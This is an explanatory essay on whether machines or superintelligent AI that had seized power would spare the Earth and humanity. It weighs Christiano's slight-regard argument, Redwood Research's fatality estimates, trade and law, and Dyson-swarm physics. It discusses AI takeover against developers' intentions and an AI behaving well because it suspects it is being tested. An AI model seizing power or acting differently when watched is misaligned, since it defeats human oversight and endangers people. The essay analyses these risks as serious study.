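*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's summary of an essay by Landry, goes further and argues that a barrier between machines and living things would have to hold forever, because a single momentary gap would let through machines that multiply and consume everything. If the chance of a gap were 0.1 per cent each year, the barrier would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. But if the chance were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in each century after that, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent. And a gap would be fatal only if the machines that got through multiplied faster than anyone could remove them.

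A critic in the discussion of *Designing for Perpetual Control* expects competent machines to reduce their risks in roughly this way. The critic argues that they would have a selfish reason to prevent uncontrolled evolution, since it would destroy almost all of them too. The reply is that machines would look after their own needs first, and people would die out before the machines attended to human needs. Self-interest could lead machines to limit copying among themselves while they went on clearing forests for solar panels.

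The critic hopes that people and machines will merge and come to share the same needs. The reply is that the living parts would perform worse, so selection would remove them. Dakara suggests that the AI replace its hardware entirely with organic material, and a defender of the substrate-needs argument accepts that the argument would hardly apply to bioengineered creatures. Such an AI would have a reason to protect the environment people live in, because it would need much the same surroundings, but it would also need air, water and food.

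## Whether machines that could live in space would leave the Earth alone

In Landry and Ellen's argument, machines ruin the Earth because they stay on it. Svedic, Moravec and Rees expected advanced machines to go to space, and some people find that reassuring. If machines can live almost anywhere, and nearly all energy and matter is elsewhere, they seem to have no reason to fight people for one small planet.

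A contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) predicted that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back", because they will have the entire universe to expand into. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar prediction in a speech. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he expects AIs to realise that most resources are in space and not in "our thin film of biosphere". Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, accepts that people and AIs compete for land now, but expects this to end when AIs find better energy in space. Bardi compares the resulting border between them to the treeline between forest and grass.

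Svedic adds that fighting brings heavy losses and that there are better places than the Earth for industry. A war would endanger the power stations and chip factories that early machines depended on. Space also has advantages for industry. Sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun is nearly seven times as strong as it is here, and no clouds block it. Launching a kilogram fast enough to escape Mercury's gravity takes about 9 megajoules, compared with 63 for the Earth's.

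### The price of the Earth's sunlight

The Sun's light spreads out over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun. At the Earth's distance of 150 million kilometres, the planet blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius of 6,370 kilometres. The Earth's share of the light is therefore

πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion. Keeping people alive without the rest of nature would take much less.

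| What the machines leave for people | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people at 100 watts each | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All the energy people use now | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The first row leaves out the losses in growing food. If crops turn 1 per cent of the light they receive into food, people would need a hundred times as much, which is still less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

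### Cheap but not free

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book that argues against building superintelligence, accept this arithmetic but not the conclusion. On the book's website, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out that you could easily keep 41 stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Yudkowsky has made the same point about the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. One part in 2.2 billion of a $170 billion fortune is $77, which Arnault could easily send to a stranger, but he would need a reason to.

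*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that an AI need not choose between the Earth and everywhere else, because it can have both. Similarly, people have plenty of land of their own, and many like chimpanzees, yet they still clear the forests where chimpanzees live.

Bardi's treeline analogy has the same weakness. Trees stop at the treeline because it is too cold for them to grow any higher. A machine that could function anywhere could also function on Earth, so no such limit would keep it away.

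An AI with modest goals might stop once it had met them, but *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a single goal without a natural end is enough to make it want more. Even an AI that only wanted one car to be red could use extra energy to check the paint and build defences against anyone who might repaint it. This assumes that the AI keeps trying to make each goal more certain, however small the gain, which people rarely do. But if a company built an AI that was content to do very little, that company or a competitor would probably go on to build a more ambitious one.

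### A slight regard for people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best counter-argument in a reply to an essay by Soares. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would be enough for the AI to spare them. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more on protecting nature, honouring gods that most people don't believe in, and many other minor concerns.

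The example of chimpanzees can also support Christiano's argument. A billionth of the world economy is about $100,000 a year, and people spend much more than that on chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are still endangered, because the land they need is worth far more than people spend on them. So slight regard for a species is enough to protect it only if doing so takes very few resources.

Soares doubts that any regard an AI had would be for people as they are, because an AI that cared a little about something like humans might prefer to build its own improved version. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful and suggests that training on human writing might give AIs about as much regard for humanity as people would have for a civilisation of octopuses, which most people would not want to wipe out. Responding to a related point, Soares says that a model's skill at predicting what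 a caring person would write is only weak evidence that the model cares.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates the risk to humans if AIs have already seized power against their developers' intentions. It gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80 per cent chance that a small motive would be enough, for a combined chance of about 70 per cent. After some adjustments, it puts the chance that industrial growth kills everyone at 15 per cent. Including deaths from the takeover itself and other causes raises the chance of extinction to about 25 per cent, and on average about half of all people would die.

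These are guesses, and the notes include a disclaimer that they are low-effort. One commenter who accepted the basic argument put the chance that a superintelligence would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Nobody has a good way to decide between 15 and 85 per cent, because nobody has observed what a superintelligence wants.

### Trade, law and being watched

An AI that cared nothing for people might spare them out of self-interest if it gained more from trading with them than from taking their land. The law of comparative advantage states that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but Yudkowsky argues that this assumes both countries keep their land. Suppose the people who farm a field can sell an AI $100 worth of goods a year, but the AI could get $1,000 worth a year by covering the field with solar panels. The AI gains more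 from trading with the farmers than from ignoring them, but it gains even more from taking the field, unless taking it costs more than $900 a year.

Law could deter AIs from stealing from people. If many AIs owned property, one that robbed people would look dangerous to the others, and they might join forces against it. This gives good reason to expect some restraint while people and AIs share the same courts, banks and contracts. That restraint becomes less reliable once AIs can respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. European governments did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, when they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without consulting Africans.

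An AI might also suspect that it was being tested, or that it would one day meet powerful aliens who would judge it by how it had treated its makers. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, which would be worthwhile if the AI saw a more than one in 2.2 billion chance of losing everything by taking it. But an AI that acted on chances this small would also have to consider observers who wanted the opposite. Soares objects that any aliens willing to give up resources in return for good behaviour would have countless other uses for them. Caution about observers could save people, but it is not a reliable protection.

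### Growth would start on the Earth

An industry that already surrounded the Sun would give up only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output by leaving the Earth its sunlight. But the first superintelligence would have only the data centres, mines and factories that people have built here. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that it could use the oceans as coolant and the Earth's matter for space probes, and that waiting would slow it down. Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth would be a much greater danger to the climate than a later structure around the Sun.

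Redwood Research expects that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. The Earth's heat limits allow a rough check. Once energy use had warmed the Earth by 1 K, only four or five more doublings would cause the loss of the oceans. If industry grew as fast in space, an AI that moved its growth there at 1 K would be at most four or five doublings behind one that kept growing on Earth. That is four or five years if industry doubles every year, and a few months if it doubles every month.

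How much a year's delay in launching probes matters to an AI depends on whether it counts the loss as a share of the galaxies it could reach or as a number of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that probes launched now at 99 per cent of the speed of light could eventually reach about 4 billion galaxies, the farthest of them now some 13 billion light years away. Because the universe is expanding, probes that leave later can reach fewer galaxies. A year's delay shortens their range by at most about a light year, which reduces the volume they can reach by about 2 parts in 10 billion, or roughly one galaxy.

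This is an even smaller share than the Earth's sunlight, and an AI that gave each of its concerns some fraction of its resources could easily give that up. But a galaxy may have 100 billion stars, or about 12 for each person on Earth. An AI that put a fixed value on each person and each star would wait a year only if it valued one person more than about 12 stars. Christiano's argument works well for the first kind of AI but may fail for the second, even if both care slightly about people.

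An AI loses more by delaying if it has rivals. If each AI's industry doubles every year, one that pauses for a month ends up with about 6 per cent less industry than its rivals, and one that pauses for a year ends up with half as much. Christiano considers conflict between competing AIs the most likely way for everyone to die after an AI takeover. The AIs might all do better by agreeing to spare the Earth, but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement.

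An AI without rivals could do most of its growth away from the Earth. If it could carry out something like Metzger and colleagues' lunar plan, and was willing to start with a small industry, it could spare the Earth most of the damage.

### Taking Mercury apart

The physicist Freeman Dyson popularised the idea of surrounding a star with solar collectors in 1960. A rigid shell would have to be impossibly strong, so most designs are for a "Dyson swarm" of separate collectors in orbit. In "Eternity in Six Hours", Armstrong and Sandberg work out how to build a swarm from material taken from Mercury to power their probes. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch fusion-powered probes to every galaxy within reach.

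Mercury weighs 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. If machines made half of it into collectors and spread them over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, each square metre would weigh 3.92 kilograms, about the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about as much energy as the Sun emits in 80 minutes.

The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the system turns a third of the sunlight into usable energy and uses a tenth of that energy to launch rock into space, which is enough for about 33 kilograms a second. Half of the material becomes new collectors, which take five years to build and position. Five years of launches produce some 670 square kilometres of collectors, which power more launches. About six such rounds are enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong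 and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

Slower growth would delay the plan less than one might expect. If the collector area doubled only once a year, it would still reach the same size in 55 years. The plan assumes full automation, including factories that can make more factories. But the lightest version is mostly thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines, and mirrors are much easier to make than chips.

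*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticises this part of the plan, and heat is indeed a serious problem. Nine-tenths of the energy is wasted or goes into processing the rock. If all of that energy turned into heat on Mercury during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. At a more manageable 1,000 K, radiating the heat away would take about 120,000 years.

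The machines could avoid much of this by processing the rock in orbit and using less of it. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The film itself would take a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Even if all the rock for it were processed on the planet, the waste heat could escape at 1,000 K in about 200 years. So 31 years looks very optimistic for the whole planet, but physics does not rule out a large swarm within a few centuries.

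Mercury could supply the matter for a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, so the machines would not need to mine the Earth to build it. But the swarm could still intercept sunlight that would otherwise reach the Earth.

### The Earth inside or outside a swarm

A swarm at Mercury's distance would come between the Earth and the Sun. According to Wright's formula, collectors in random orbits, which sometimes shade one another, catch a share 1 − e^(−τ) of the light, where τ is their total area divided by the area of the sphere they orbit on. If their total area equalled the sphere's, τ would be 1 and they would catch 63 per cent of the light, leaving the Earth with 37 per cent of its sunlight. Three times as many collectors would leave it with 5 per cent.

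The Earth would not necessarily freeze, because the energy the collectors caught would leave the swarm as infrared. If the machines used all the power within the swarm and radiated equally in every direction, nearly as much energy would reach the Earth as before. But plants can't grow on that infrared, so forests, plankton and ordinary farms would die even if the planet stayed warm.

A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the planet, but it would send heat back inwards. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied this for collectors made of solar cells. A complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A partial one, at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, could turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity, nearly 800 billion times the power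 people use today, while warming the Earth by less than 3 K. Building it would take 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt, so the machines would have to dismantle at least one planet.

Peters's partial sphere shows that a machine civilisation could collect an enormous amount of power and leave the Earth habitable. But an AI that wanted all of the Sun's power would have to give up most of it to stop at a partial sphere. It would give up far less by building a swarm inside the Earth's orbit, with a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth.

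### Leaving a gap

Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so one empty slot among them would not stay lined up with it. At Mercury's distance, they would overtake the Earth every 116 days. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a gap that follows the Earth is physically possible but says it would take some effort. For example, each collector could turn edge-on to the Sun as it passed in front of the Earth.

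The gap would have to be much wider than the Earth, because sunlight reaches the planet from every part of the Sun's broad disc. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across to leave the whole disc visible from the Earth. A collector crossing the middle of the gap would be out of use for about six and a half hours every 116 days. The gap would let through about one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light, 30,000 times the amount that reaches the Earth. More collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed the planet, which would reduce the loss towards the Earth's own share of one part in 2.2 billion.

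Infrared from the rest of the swarm would still be a problem. If the Earth received its normal sunlight and an equal amount of infrared, it would warm by about 70 K before feedbacks, enough to lose its oceans. The machines would have to aim their heat elsewhere, which they could do with radiators lying parallel to the plane of the Earth's orbit. These would send most of the heat above and below that plane, where there are no planets. Sparing the Earth would therefore take some planning as well as sunlight, but it should still require very little of the resources of machines that could build the swarm.

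### What machines need and what they want

If machines could function in any environment, they would not need to take the Earth, but that would not give them a reason to spare it. A machine's physical needs determine how much it would lose by sparing the Earth, and its goals and fear of others determine whether it would accept that loss.

| | Has at least a slight regard for people | Has no regard for people |
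|---|---|---|
| Needs a living Earth | Has two reasons to protect it | Protects the plants and plankton it needs, but perhaps not people |
| Can live anywhere | Spares the Earth if its regard is worth the price | Spares the Earth only if trade, law or caution makes that worthwhile |

Lovelock's early cyborgs belong in the top row. If they stopped needing living things to cool the planet, people would have to depend more on the cyborgs' goodwill. Tolerating a wider range of environments can therefore make a machine more dangerous to people if it has no regard for them. If it has some, the wider tolerance helps, because the machine can look after people and still achieve nearly all its other goals.

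Noah Smith, an economics writer quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), wants to speed up the development of space so that people and AIs compete less for scarce resources. He also suggests letting a fairly smart AI change its own goals, so that it could make itself content instead of pursuing things in the outside world.

Smith's proposal to develop space would let an AI give up less by sparing the Earth, especially if the first large robot factories were on the Moon, because less of the early growth would then have to happen here. That could be enough to sway an AI with a weak preference for keeping people alive. An indifferent AI would mostly just need people and their factories for less time. Smith's other proposal concerns the AI's goals, but an AI that could rewrite its goals might not choose contentment, and its developers would have little reason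 to sell a contented one.
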